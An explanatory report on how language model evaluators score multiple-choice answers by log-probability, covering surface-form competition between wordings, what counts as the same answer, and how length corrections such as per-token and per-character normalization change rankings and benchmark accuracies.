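# Surface-form competition and length effects when scoring answers by language model probability

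## How does a language model assign a probability to an answer?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. To find out which answer to a question a model favors, researchers take a list of possible answers, compare their probabilities as continuations of the question, and count the most probable as the model's answer. But the text a model scores highest may not express the answer it favors. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, tested a small model on a school science question about ecological relationships. The model scored the wrong option, "mutualism", above the correct one, "parasite-host". But it scored "parasitism", which was not on the list, far higher than either.

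### From tokens to a score

Before a model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token is often a word or part of a word and comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has 128,000 entries for each of the models that Janeiro and colleagues trained. Given the text so far, the model outputs only the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities add up to 1. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains a widely used evaluation program, points out that evaluators must therefore decide how to score a whole answer, since most answers are longer than one token.

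The usual solution is the chain rule of probability. Suppose the prompt (the text the model receives) asks what Earth's core mostly consists of, and the answer to score is "molten iron", which we can take to be two tokens. Right after the prompt, the model gives "molten" a probability of 0.2. With "molten" in place, it gives "iron" a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Note that 0.5 is not the probability of "iron" as an answer to the question. It is the probability of "iron" once "molten" already stands before it. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made up of *k* tokens, the rule reads:

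$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times P(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

To score an answer without having the model generate text, the evaluator appends the answer to the prompt, runs the model over the combined text, and reads off the probability the model gave each answer token at its position.

In practice, evaluators add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, mainly because the product can be too small for a computer to store. An answer of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but its log-probability is about −115. For "molten iron", the natural logs of 0.2 and 0.5 are −1.61 and −0.69, so the log-probability is −2.30, which is the natural log of 0.1. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and the closer to zero, the more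 probable the text. An answer's *raw score* is the log-probability of its full text given the prompt, with no correction.

Taking logs keeps the options in the same order and turns ratios into differences. In the ecology question, the raw scores were −3.6 for "mutualism", −4.2 for "parasite-host" and −0.5 for "parasitism". The gap of 0.6 between the two listed options means that the model gave "mutualism" about 1.8 times the probability of "parasite-host". The gap of 3.7 between "parasite-host" and "parasitism" means that it gave "parasitism" about 40 times the probability of "parasite-host".

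Only the gaps between scores matter for ranking options. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, and the top option can have a very low probability. On a genetics question from the same test, the model's top choice was the correct option, "Genes control inherited traits in organisms", with a raw score of −20.1, or a probability of about two in a billion. It ranked first because the next-highest option scored −20.5. Its probability is low because a sentence about genes can begin in many ways, each of them unlikely, so the low value doesn't indicate that the model was in doubt about genetics.

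So an option has a probability of its own and also a share of whatever probability the listed options hold between them. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, keep the two apart as separate measures. For the ecology question the raw scores that Janeiro and colleagues report work out as follows:

| Option | Raw score | Probability | Share among the four |
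|---|---|---|---|
| mutualism | −3.6 | 0.027 | 43% |
| parasite-host (correct) | −4.2 | 0.015 | 24% |
| commensalism | −4.2 | 0.015 | 24% |
| predator-prey | −5.2 | 0.006 | 9% |

The model assigns a total probability of about 6 percent to the four strings and the rest to text that is not on the list. The 43 percent in the last column therefore does not mean that the model was 43 percent confident in mutualism.

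### Two ways to put the question

Evaluators put multiple-choice questions to a model in two main formats, and the raw score measures something different in each. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, illustrate both with a question about Earth's core, which a shortened version can stand in for here. In the *cloze format* the prompt contains only the question:

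> Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
> Answer:

The evaluator places "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn after the last line and compares their raw scores. The options never appear in the prompt, so "iron" gets the same raw score whatever the other options are. For the same reason, the format cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above", as Gu and colleagues note.

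In the *lettered format* the prompt lists the options, and the evaluator scores only the letters:

> Question: Which material makes up most of Earth's core?
> A. basalt
> B. iron
> C. magma
> D. quartz
> Answer:

Each candidate is now a single letter, so the wording of "iron" no longer directly affects the score. But the model has to match the material to its letter, which is a separate skill. According to Gu and colleagues, the cloze format goes back to the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI's researchers found that the model did much better with it. A model trained only to continue text isn't especially likely to follow a list of options with a bare letter. Stronger models handle the lettered format well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, scores each base model (one without further training to follow instructions) in both formats and keeps the better result.

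Qian and colleagues also include a hybrid format in their comparison, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores their full text. Terminology varies between papers. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024), for instance, uses "cloze" for scoring the letters A to D with the options in the prompt, which is the lettered format in this report's terms.

### Who uses these scores

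People who build and run benchmarks use log-probability scoring the most. In *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each, and had five openly available models rank the options by log-probability. They chose this method partly because a program that searches a model's written response for its answer can miss a correct one surrounded by conversational text. Sampling also introduces chance, whereas log-probabilities are nearly the same on every run. Gu and colleagues warn that differences in hardware or batch size can still shift the arithmetic enough to change the ranking when options score very close together. The method also requires access to token probabilities. Raimondi and colleagues could not get these for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash through the public interfaces they used, so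 those models had to write out their choice.

They also claim that ranking by log-probability reduces the influence of the order and phrasing of the options. This is right about order, at least when the evaluator scores each option separately and the prompt does not list them. The claim about phrasing is hard to accept, because "parasite-host" and "parasitism" differ in little besides phrasing, yet their raw scores differ by 3.7.

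Developers also use such scores while a model is still in training. Qian and colleagues compared ways of evaluating 26 models of two billion parameters each, which differed only in their training data. A developer might use this sort of comparison to choose a dataset for a larger model. Here the probability of the correct answer can be more informative than the ranking of the answers, because the probability can rise steadily without improving accuracy until the correct answer becomes more probable than the alternatives.

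Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models often phrase their questions so that the answer comes next in the text. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite for tracing what models know back to their training data, includes instructions for rewriting questions as unfinished statements. A question about a television show becomes "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", which stops just before "HBO". Because a language model predicts how text continues, a researcher can then read the probability of the answer directly from the model's output.

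A smaller group of studies measures preferences or dispositions in this way, without sampling any text. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, gave seven models a task adapted from a board game, in which a player hints at a hidden pair of objects by picking one option from a fixed menu. Huynh took each model's pick from the probabilities of the options, a method that always produces a pick, even if the model has no real preference. Across all 21 combinations of the seven models and three scoring rules, the picks depended on which objects the model had to hint at, but in 8 of them the result was statistically no different from random picking on the measure the task was meant to capture. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), which uses log-probabilities to rank pairs of responses, warns that a response can be more likely without being more useful,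 safer or more correct.

### The string, the answer and the ranking

Most confusion about raw scores comes from mixing up three things: the probability that the model produces one exact string, the probability that it expresses a certain answer in any words, and its ranking of the listed options as answers.

The raw score is the exact probability that the model's continuation begins with the string, split into tokens the way the tokenizer normally splits it. If one drew a thousand continuations of the ecology question from the model's unaltered probabilities, about 15 should begin with "parasite-host", 27 with "mutualism" and 600 with "parasitism". The score of "iron" therefore includes the cases where the model would have gone on to write "iron and nickel". For this reason, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve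 Accuracy*, assume that no option is the beginning of another. If "iron" and "iron oxide" were both options, continuations that begin with "iron oxide" would count towards both.

The probability of an answer in any words is a sum. Wiegreffe and colleagues write it as the total over the set of all strings that mean the same as the listed option:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{wordings of the answer}} P(z \mid x)$$

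The listed string is one term of this sum, so its probability sets a floor under the total and no more than that. As Wiegreffe and colleagues observe, nobody can usually compute the total, because nobody has the full set of wordings. Sometimes a few terms are enough, though. If we accept "parasitism" as another wording of "parasite-host", the two together hold about 0.62 of the probability in the ecology question. Everything else the model might write, including every possible wording of mutualism, has to share the remaining 0.38. So the model did favor the correct answer, and the ranking of the four listed strings put it in second place. (Janeiro and colleagues picked this example to illustrate the effect. They also show cases where new wordings turned a right choice into a wrong one, so it would be a mistake to assume that models always know more than their raw scores suggest.)

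Evaluators usually want to know how the model would rank a particular set of options if it had to choose among them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) note in *Surface Form Competition* that people choose from the options in front of them, while a language model spreads its probability over every possible string. In the cloze format, the model never receives the list of options, so the evaluator compares them afterwards. Their example is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but when "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" has the higher probability. The model and the question are the same in both cases, so the ranking changes only because the string does.

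The raw score is therefore a proxy for the probability of the answer in any wording, and for the ranking of the options. It can be a good proxy, as when the options are two countries called by their everyday names. It gets worse when one option has an unusual wording, because most of that answer's probability then belongs to wordings that nobody scored. It also gets worse when the options differ much in length, because each additional token multiplies the score by a number that is at most 1.

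## How do different wordings of the same answer divide its probability?

In 2021, Holtzman and colleagues named the problem with unusual wordings "surface-form competition". Their main example, from a test of everyday knowledge, asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but a model that continues the question freely is far more likely to write "bathtub", and the probability of "bathtub" does not count towards "whirlpool bath". So a model can put most of its probability on sensible answers and still score "puddle" above "whirlpool bath".

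*Surface-form competition* occurs when an answer's probability is divided among several wordings but the evaluator scores only one of them. For example, GPT-3 switches its answer to "Canada" when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" on the list. Wordings can differ by as little as a capital letter.

### Answer classes and wording shares

Wiegreffe and colleagues turned the idea into a formula two years later. Their starting point is the sum over all wordings of an answer, introduced above. The set of wordings is the option's *answer class*, and the sum is the probability of the class. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.4, to borrow an illustration from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, the class has a probability of 0.9. The amount of competition on a question is whatever the listed wordings leave out, added up over the options:

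$$\text{competition} = \sum_{\text{options}} \big[\, P(\text{answer class} \mid x) - P(\text{listed wording} \mid x) \,\big]$$

Without competition between wordings, the chosen option would be the one whose wordings have the highest total probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues could not compute the amount of competition directly, so they measured an upper bound on it. An evaluator who counts "United States" should not also add "United States of America", as with "iron" and "iron oxide".

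The *wording share* is the fraction of a class's probability that falls on one particular wording. In other words, it is the probability that the model uses this wording, given that it expresses this answer at all. From that definition it follows that

$$P(\text{wording} \mid x) = P(\text{answer class} \mid x) \times \text{wording share}$$

A raw score therefore mixes two quantities. One is how probable the answer is, and the other is how often the model would phrase the answer that way. Here is an invented example, with made-up probabilities for the question about the most populous nation in North America:

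| Answer class | Wording | Probability | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (total 0.60) | United States | 0.25 | 42% |
| | USA | 0.20 | 33% |
| | America | 0.12 | 20% |
| | U.S. of A. | 0.03 | 5% |
| Canada (total 0.05) | Canada | 0.04 | 80% |
| | the Dominion of Canada | 0.01 | 20% |

The remaining 0.35 of the probability goes to other text. This model gives the United States twelve times the probability of Canada. But if the options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", raw scoring picks Canada, because "U.S. of A." has probability 0.03 and "Canada" has 0.04. Raw scoring picks the United States if the list uses any of its other three names instead.

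If every option's listed wording has the same share, the shares cancel in the identity and the raw ranking matches the ranking of the classes, even if all the shares are tiny. If the shares differ, a less probable class can score higher, which happens when the ratio of shares in its favor exceeds the ratio of class probabilities against it. Here the United States is 12 times as probable as Canada as a class, but "Canada" has 16 times the wording share of "U.S. of A." (80 percent against 5), so Canada scores higher.

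The amount of competition is therefore also a poor guide to whether the ranking is wrong. With "U.S. of A." and "Canada" as the options, the formula gives 0.57 + 0.01 = 0.58. With "United States" and "Canada" it still gives 0.36, yet the ranking is right. When two classes are close in probability, even a very small amount of competition can make the ranking wrong. Suppose two classes have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05, and their listed wordings have 0.04 and 0.05. The competition is only 0.02, but the raw ranking wrongly puts the second class first.

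Holtzman and colleagues write that scoring methods that ignore competition favor answers with fewer paraphrases. This is a fair rule of thumb, but a wording with more paraphrases can still hold a larger share of its class's probability. In the table, "United States" is one of four wordings and holds 42 percent, while "the Dominion of Canada" is one of two and holds 20 percent.

### Why finite probability is not the fault

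Holtzman and colleagues attribute the effect to probability being finite. All strings share the same total, so probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". But it is equally unavailable to "puddle", so the shared total cannot explain why "puddle" should get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath".

Proportional rescaling cannot change the order of the options, because it multiplies all their probabilities by the same number. In the invented example, suppose we remove every string except "U.S. of A." and "Canada", including all the rival wordings, and scale up the remaining two probabilities until they add up to 1. "U.S. of A." now has a probability of 0.43 and "Canada" has 0.57, so Canada still leads by the same ratio, 4 to 3.

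The ranking is wrong because it scores only one of the names for the United States. The other three have a combined probability of 0.57, which the model also gave to the United States. Rescaling redistributes this 0.57 in proportion to the listed scores, so more than half of it goes to Canada. To correct the ranking, an evaluator has to count each wording's probability toward the answer it expresses, which requires a judgment about meaning that can't be read from the probabilities.

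### Does the class total track what a model gets right?

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's wordings is useful only if the total is related to the model's accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested for such a relation in more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics questions, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and took the fraction in the largest group as the model's confidence. They then checked whether confidence matched accuracy, for example whether a model was right on about 70 percent of the questions where its largest group held 70 percent of the responses.

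For base models the match was good in nearly every case, whether the prompt called for a word or phrase or for a complete sentence. A sentence can vary much more than a single word, so any one exact string will usually have a much lower probability, but the class total remained informative.

The proposed explanation is that training rewards a model for getting these totals right. If a model were systematically overconfident in its most probable answers, it could improve its predictions by lowering the probability of every wording of those answers together. Training should produce this correction, provided the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to give each answer. Consistent with this, base models lost their calibration on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step first, since they could not predict which answer the reasoning would reach. Many models further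 trained to follow instructions were overconfident. The good calibration therefore applies to base models that answer immediately, and only to the most probable class, whereas a multiple-choice test may list options that the model would hardly ever produce.

### What counts as the same answer?

So far we have assumed that we know which strings express the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues group "bath" and "bathtub" with "whirlpool bath", but neither is a paraphrase. A paraphrase would be something like "whirlpool tub". "Bathtub" is a more general term, since most bathtubs don't have the water jets of a whirlpool bath, and "swimming pool" would be a different answer that is also correct.

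The total measures how much the model favors a whirlpool bath if the evaluator counts only paraphrases, but how much it favors any suitable answer if bathtubs and swimming pools count too. The broader measure may well be useful, but the evaluator has then used the answer key to build the class. The correct option has an unfair advantage if the wrong options get only their strict paraphrases.

General terms also make classes overlap. The list in this question contains both "cup" and "coffee cup". If a class may include more specific terms, the probability of "coffee cup" counts towards both options.

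More specific answers can be wrong outright. *CFMatch* (2024), a paper on automatic answer grading, includes a question about how oxygenated blood gets from the lungs back to the heart. The reference answer is "pulmonary circulation", and the paper rejects "pulmonary venous system" because it covers only part of the system. In other cases it is hard to tell whether two wordings give the same answer. Janeiro and colleagues treat "Streak test" and "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" as two wordings of one option, and found that models prefer the shorter one. The first is the name of a test and the second describes how to do it, so they are interchangeable if the question asks how to identify a mineral, but not if it asks what the procedure is called.

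Whether two wordings belong to the same class depends on the question. "America" belongs with "United States" when the question asks for a nation, but not when it asks which landmass was named after Amerigo Vespucci. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, give the example of "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers", which are the same answer when the question is which types of teachers are retiring, but different answers to almost any other question. In *PEDANTS* (2024), "her boyfriend" and "Kristy's boyfriend" match because the question has already mentioned Kristy. *The partition semantics of questions, syntactically* makes the general point that if the context establishes that two expressions refer to the same individual, a statement about one can answer a question about the other.

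In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 completes "The bar closed because" with "it was 3 AM" at a raw score of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" at about −20, which makes the later time roughly 55 times less probable. They regard this gap as undesirable because both answers are correct and similar in meaning. The two are nearly the same as reasons for a bar to close, but as answers to "When did the bar close?" they differ by half an hour, so it should be acceptable for a model to give them different probabilities.

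#### Tests for sameness

Kuhn and colleagues propose counting two answers as the same if each implies the other, given the question. The rule includes the question because "Paris" on its own implies nothing about France. They had a small language model apply the rule to pairs of answers and compared its output with their own labels for 300 responses. The output matched their labels about 93 percent of the time on one set of questions and 96 percent on another.

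A looser rule is to ask whether one answer could replace the other without loss. Bulian and colleagues gave their raters this rule, which suits grading because an answer may improve on the reference. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the reference answer was "HIV/AIDS", and raters accepted an answer that added the use of immunosuppressive medication. The short answer could not replace the longer one, because it would leave out relevant information. A relation that holds in only one direction can't divide strings into separate classes, so it can't supply the totals in the competition formula.

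Requiring implication in both directions avoids that problem but makes the rule strict. In an example from *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024), the automatic test separated two accurate accounts of heating ice because they gave the information in a different order. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with those of a human rater. Two methods based on implication and one based on numerical similarity between texts scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

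Human judgments also vary, though two of Bulian and colleagues' raters reached the same verdict on the same pair of answers 92 percent of the time. That is high enough to make answer classes usable, but raters will always dispute some strings. A disputed string with little probability hardly affects the total. If the disputed string is "bathtub", it could decide the result, so it makes sense to work out the ranking both with and without it.

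### Why a raw score can be low

Suppose a listed wording has a probability of 0.03, or a raw score of about −3.5. The identity allows for three quite different situations behind that number, shown here with invented figures:

| Situation | Class probability | Where the rest of the class's probability lies |
|---|---|---|
| The model disfavors the answer | 0.03 | Nowhere: the listed wording holds all of it |
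| The listed wording is rare | 0.60 | One common wording holds 0.57 |
| The answer splits among many wordings | 0.60 | Nineteen other wordings hold 0.03 each |

The raw score is the same in all three cases. If the listed wording is rare, an evaluator can fix the score by listing the common wording instead, but if the answer's probability is split evenly among its wordings, no choice of wording helps, because none has more than 5 percent of the class's probability.

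How rare a wording is for a model depends on the model's training text. Janeiro and colleagues trained two small models on the same documents, but translated one model's copy into Spanish and back into English. With raw scoring, the model trained on the original text scored 72.3 percent on a set of easy science questions, and the other scored 70.0 percent. This gap is consistent with the test's phrasing being closer to one model's training text than to the other's, but translation may also have removed some content, so the two models may not have learned the same information.

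A researcher can sometimes tell the situations apart by scoring a few more wordings. In the ecology question, if "parasitism" counts as the same answer as "parasite-host", the listed wording has at most 2.4 percent of that answer's total probability, and its low score came from the phrasing. Failing to find a higher-scoring wording is less informative, since the answer may have low probability in every wording or the researcher may not have thought of the right words.

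The standard example, "whirlpool bath", is not a clear case of surface-form competition. If "bathtub" is a different answer, its high probability means that the model gives more probability to an answer that isn't on the list, and "whirlpool bath" scores low at least partly because the model rates it a less likely answer. Holtzman and colleagues also point out that the phrase is rare. People write about puddles far more often than about whirlpool baths, so "puddle" may get a higher probability whatever the question is. Their correction, domain-conditional PMI, aims to remove that advantage by subtracting the log-probability that each option has after a generic prompt.

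## Why does length change an answer's score, and what do length corrections do?

An answer can have a low raw score because its wording is rare or because it is long. Each added token multiplies the answer's probability by at most 1, so adding tokens can never raise it. If "molten iron" has a probability of 0.1, as in the earlier example, and the model then assigns 0.3 to "and" and 0.5 to "nickel", the longer answer "molten iron and nickel" has a probability of 0.015.

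This rule applies only to a text and its own beginning. A longer string can easily be more probable than an unrelated shorter one. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.66, which is higher than that of most one-token answers. But long answers rarely consist of such predictable tokens, and EleutherAI warns that raw scoring is therefore biased toward short options.

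### Why longer answers score lower

Whether an evaluator should correct for this depends on why the longer answer scores lower. Often the longer answer is more specific. If the question is when the Battle of Waterloo took place, "in June 1815" is a stronger claim than "in 1815", and a model trained on texts that give different months should assign it less probability. Canceling that difference would discard information about which answer the model rates as more probable.

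A longer answer also tends to have more near-equivalent wordings, so each has a smaller wording share. For example, a sentence with five places where either of two words would do equally well has 32 wordings. If the model divides the probability evenly among them, each gets about 3 percent of the total, which lowers its raw score by about 3.5.

Holtzman and colleagues mention a third possible cause. A language model never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, and it may give too much total probability to tokens that make no sense in context. If 5 percent is lost this way at every step, a two-token answer keeps 90 percent of the probability it should have, but a twenty-token answer keeps only 36 percent.

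An ideal correction would undo the losses from alternative wordings and leakage but keep the loss from a stronger claim. No correction based only on length can do that, because length doesn't indicate which of these lowered an answer's score.

Developers of machine translation systems encountered this problem earlier. These systems search for the output with the highest probability, and researchers found that searching more thoroughly could make translations worse, because the highest-scoring output was often very short and sometimes empty. An empty translation needs only one prediction, the marker that ends the text, while a full translation's probability is also multiplied by a probability for every token. Developers added length penalties, which typically divide the log-probability by the output's length or by a power of it.

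### Dividing by length

Evaluators of multiple-choice answers use the same idea. If |*y*| is the length of answer *y*, the general form is

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|^{\alpha}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives the raw score, α = 1 gives full length normalization, and values in between correct partly for length. Length can be measured in tokens, characters or bytes (units of computer storage; an unaccented English letter takes up one).

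The unit used to measure length can change which option scores highest. In this invented example, option A has 2 tokens and 20 bytes, perhaps because it is two long but common words. Option B has 4 tokens and 16 bytes.

| Score | Option A | Option B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −5 | −6 | A |
| Per byte | −0.25 | −0.375 | A |
| Per token | −2.5 | −1.5 | B |
| Tokens, α = 0.1 | −4.67 | −5.22 | A |
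| Tokens, α = 0.5 | −3.54 | −3.00 | B |

The two options tie when 5/2^α = 6/4^α, which simplifies to 2^α = 1.2, or α ≈ 0.26. Below that value A wins, and above it B wins. An evaluator can't determine from the model's probabilities which side of 0.26 to choose. One could tune α on questions with known answers, but the best value would then depend on how length correlates with correctness in those particular questions.

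EleutherAI's evaluation program reports raw and per-byte results for multiple-choice tasks. It omits per-token scores because they depend on the tokenizer as well as on the probabilities. OpenAI's researchers used per-token scores for most tasks when they evaluated GPT-3. Subtracting an answer's prior log-probability requires running the model a second time, but raw, per-byte and per-token scores do not.

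For plain English text, dividing by bytes and dividing by characters give the same result, but other scripts differ. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, reports that a Khmer character typically takes three bytes. If all the options are in Khmer, the factor of three cancels and the ranking stays the same. If one option is in Khmer and another in English, the per-byte rule divides the Khmer option's score by about three times its character count and the English option's score by its character count.

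Dividing by characters can also distort a comparison of single words. *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Italian tasks, includes prompts that ask for the sentiment of a tweet, with "Positivo", "Negativo", "Neutro" and "Misto" (mixed) as the options. If a model gives "Misto" a probability of 0.22 and "Positivo" 0.14, the raw score favors "Misto". But "Misto" has five letters and "Positivo" has eight, so their log probabilities per character are −0.30 and −0.25, and "Positivo" wins only because it is longer. Other prompts in the benchmark list the options, and only the letters A to D are scored, so length normalization has no effect.

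Evaluators often use different scoring rules for different benchmarks. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), a paper on training methods, uses per-character scores for five benchmarks and a correction for prior probability for three others. It uses raw scores for BLiMP, a grammar test that compares whole sentences. Two numbers in the same results table may therefore come from different scoring rules.

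### What the average measures

A per-token score is an average of log-probabilities. Undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for an answer of *k* tokens is the *k*-th root of their product:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})\right) = P(y \mid x)^{1/k}$$

In the invented case this is 0.08 for option A and 0.22 for option B, although their probabilities are 0.007 and 0.002.

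*LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, calls this quantity a normalized probability and uses it to measure how strongly a model favors an answer. The name is a bit misleading, because the result is no longer the probability of any answer. For example, if two different ten-token responses to the same prompt each have a probability of 0.01, their geometric means are both 0.63. These add up to 1.26, but the probabilities of different responses can't add up to more than 1. A geometric mean of 0.63 means that the tokens were fairly predictable on average, even though the model would produce each response only about once in a hundred tries.

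Averaging can also reward padding. Adding a token raises the average whenever that token's log-probability is above the average so far, and the later words of a stock phrase usually meet this condition. Return to the question of which material makes up most of Earth's core, with these invented scores:

| Option | Tokens | Raw score | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iron | 1 | −1.6 | −1.60 | −0.40 |
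| magma | 1 | −4.0 | −4.00 | −0.80 |
| magma from the center of the Earth | 7 | −5.2 | −0.74 | −0.15 |

The six extra words each have a log-probability of −0.2, or a probability of about 0.82. They make the wrong answer less probable but move it from last place to first under both corrections, even though the model gives "iron" more than 30 times its probability. Two such words would have been enough under the per-token rule. Dividing by characters can replace a bias toward short answers with one toward long answers, although Qian and colleagues write that it removes the length bias.

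*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests whether models make verbs agree with their subjects. For some verbs, the plural form is one token and the singular is two. After the early stages of training, the two-token singular always had the higher average score per token, probably because the second token of a split word is easy to predict from the first. Averaging therefore picks the singular even after a plural subject, where it is ungrammatical. The paper concludes that dividing by the number of tokens is too strong a correction here.

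### Does averaging pick more correct answers?

Holtzman and colleagues compared raw and per-token scoring on 16 test sets. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the effect of averaging on accuracy ranged from a large gain to a large loss. These are six of the results:

| Benchmark | Task | Raw | Per token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | continue a description of an event | 57.6% | 77.2% | +19.6 |
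| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 33.2% | 43.8% | +10.6 |
| StoryCloze | choose a story's ending | 79.3% | 83.1% | +3.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 61.0% | 57.4% | −3.6 |
| ARC-Easy | easier school science | 73.5% | 67.0% | −6.5 |
| TREC | classify a question by type | 47.2% | 25.4% | −21.8 |

The two rules necessarily gave identical results where every option was a single token. On TREC, averaging cut the model's number of correct answers by nearly half. Such losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that averaging only corrects a defect in raw scores.

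They also hypothesize that averaging works, when it does, because the number of tokens is a crude estimate of an answer's prior probability. Common tokenizers tend to produce vocabularies in which most tokens are about equally frequent. If all tokens were equally frequent and we ignored context, each token would reduce an answer's prior probability by the same factor. The log of the prior would then be proportional to the number of tokens, and dividing by that number would amount to comparing the answer's score with its score without the question.

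Even if this holds, dividing by the number of tokens differs from subtracting the prior log-probability, which is what domain-conditional PMI does. Suppose each token lowers the prior log-probability by 0.4. In the invented case, subtracting the prior gives −4.2 for option A and −4.4 for option B, so A stays ahead, whereas dividing by the number of tokens puts B ahead.

To test the hypothesis, researchers could score the options of several benchmarks after a generic prompt and check how well token count predicts those scores. Averaging should help most on benchmarks where token count predicts the scores well, and it should stop helping when the options compared have the same prior probability but different numbers of tokens. Existing results are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. On HellaSwag, CommonsenseQA and TREC, averaging and subtracting the prior moved the largest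 model's accuracy in opposite directions, which wouldn't happen if one were a good stand-in for the other.

A more recent comparison adds per-character scores. In July 2026, Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, studied models small enough to run on a phone, alongside somewhat larger ones. They took four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on each of five benchmarks. One version of each model saw only the correct answers during this training, and the evaluators then ranked the options by log-probability. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model the accuracies were:

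| Benchmark | Raw | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 50.1% | 64.7% | 66.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 51.3% | 56.5% | 55.7% |
| SciQ (science) | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| WinoGrande (fill in a blank) | 66.3% | 65.5% | not used |

HellaSwag again gained the most. Per-character scoring was 12 to 19 points better than raw scoring there, depending on model size, and about 2 points better than per-token scoring at all four sizes. With more than 10,000 questions, 2 points is a real difference. On ARC-Challenge, per-token scoring did best for three of the four models, but by at most 1.5 points on 1,172 questions, which is too little to show which method is better. On WinoGrande, averaging made the results slightly worse at every size.

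Sood and Savelka suggest that counting characters may control for length better than counting tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA. The evidence is good for HellaSwag, but on PIQA the lead was small and disappeared for the two larger models trained only on correct answers. For models trained to pick a letter from a list of options and scored in that format, raw scores were more accurate on HellaSwag than either correction at every model size. The largest of these models reached 95.3 percent with raw scores and 88.4 percent with per-character scores.

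### When models prefer long options

Dividing by length makes sense if raw scores favor short answers. In the lettered format, a long option's extra tokens don't lower its score, because only the letter is scored. Length can still affect scores in this format, and it may raise the scores of longer options.

In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (October 2026) tested models that take both images and text. Each question showed a photo, such as a bird, dog or car, with four descriptions to choose from. GPT-4o rewrote the options to produce four versions of every question: all options long, all options short (about half as long), a short correct option among long wrong ones, and a long correct option among short wrong ones. The correct option kept its position in all four versions. The full set has 5,976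 questions.

On bird questions whose options did not name the species, the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL got 64.9 percent right when all options were long and 61.0 percent when all were short. Accuracy fell to 26.6 percent with a short correct option among long wrong ones, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and rose to 93.4 percent with a long correct option among short wrong ones. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, scoring 45.2 and 92.8 percent in these two cases. Blurring the photos widened the gap for Qwen2.5-VL, so length seems to matter more when the image gives less information.

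Some of the rise may be legitimate, since a long correct description mentions more features that the model can match with the photo. The fall is harder to justify, because a long wrong description contains more details that conflict with the photo, which should make it easier to reject.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues then tried corrections on the same model. Here are two of the four sets of results:

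| Questions | Correction | Short option correct | Long option correct | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, species not named | none | 26.6% | 93.4% | |
| | length, α = 0.1 | 30.5% | 92.2% | +1.4 |
| | length, α = 1 | 41.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| | prior probability | 46.5% | 74.5% | +0.5 |
| Dogs, breed named | none | 58.8% | 93.3% | |
| | length, α = 0.1 | 58.7% | 92.3% | −0.6 |
| | length, α = 1 | 67.0% | 86.7% | +0.8 |
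| | prior probability | 69.7% | 78.5% | −2.0 |

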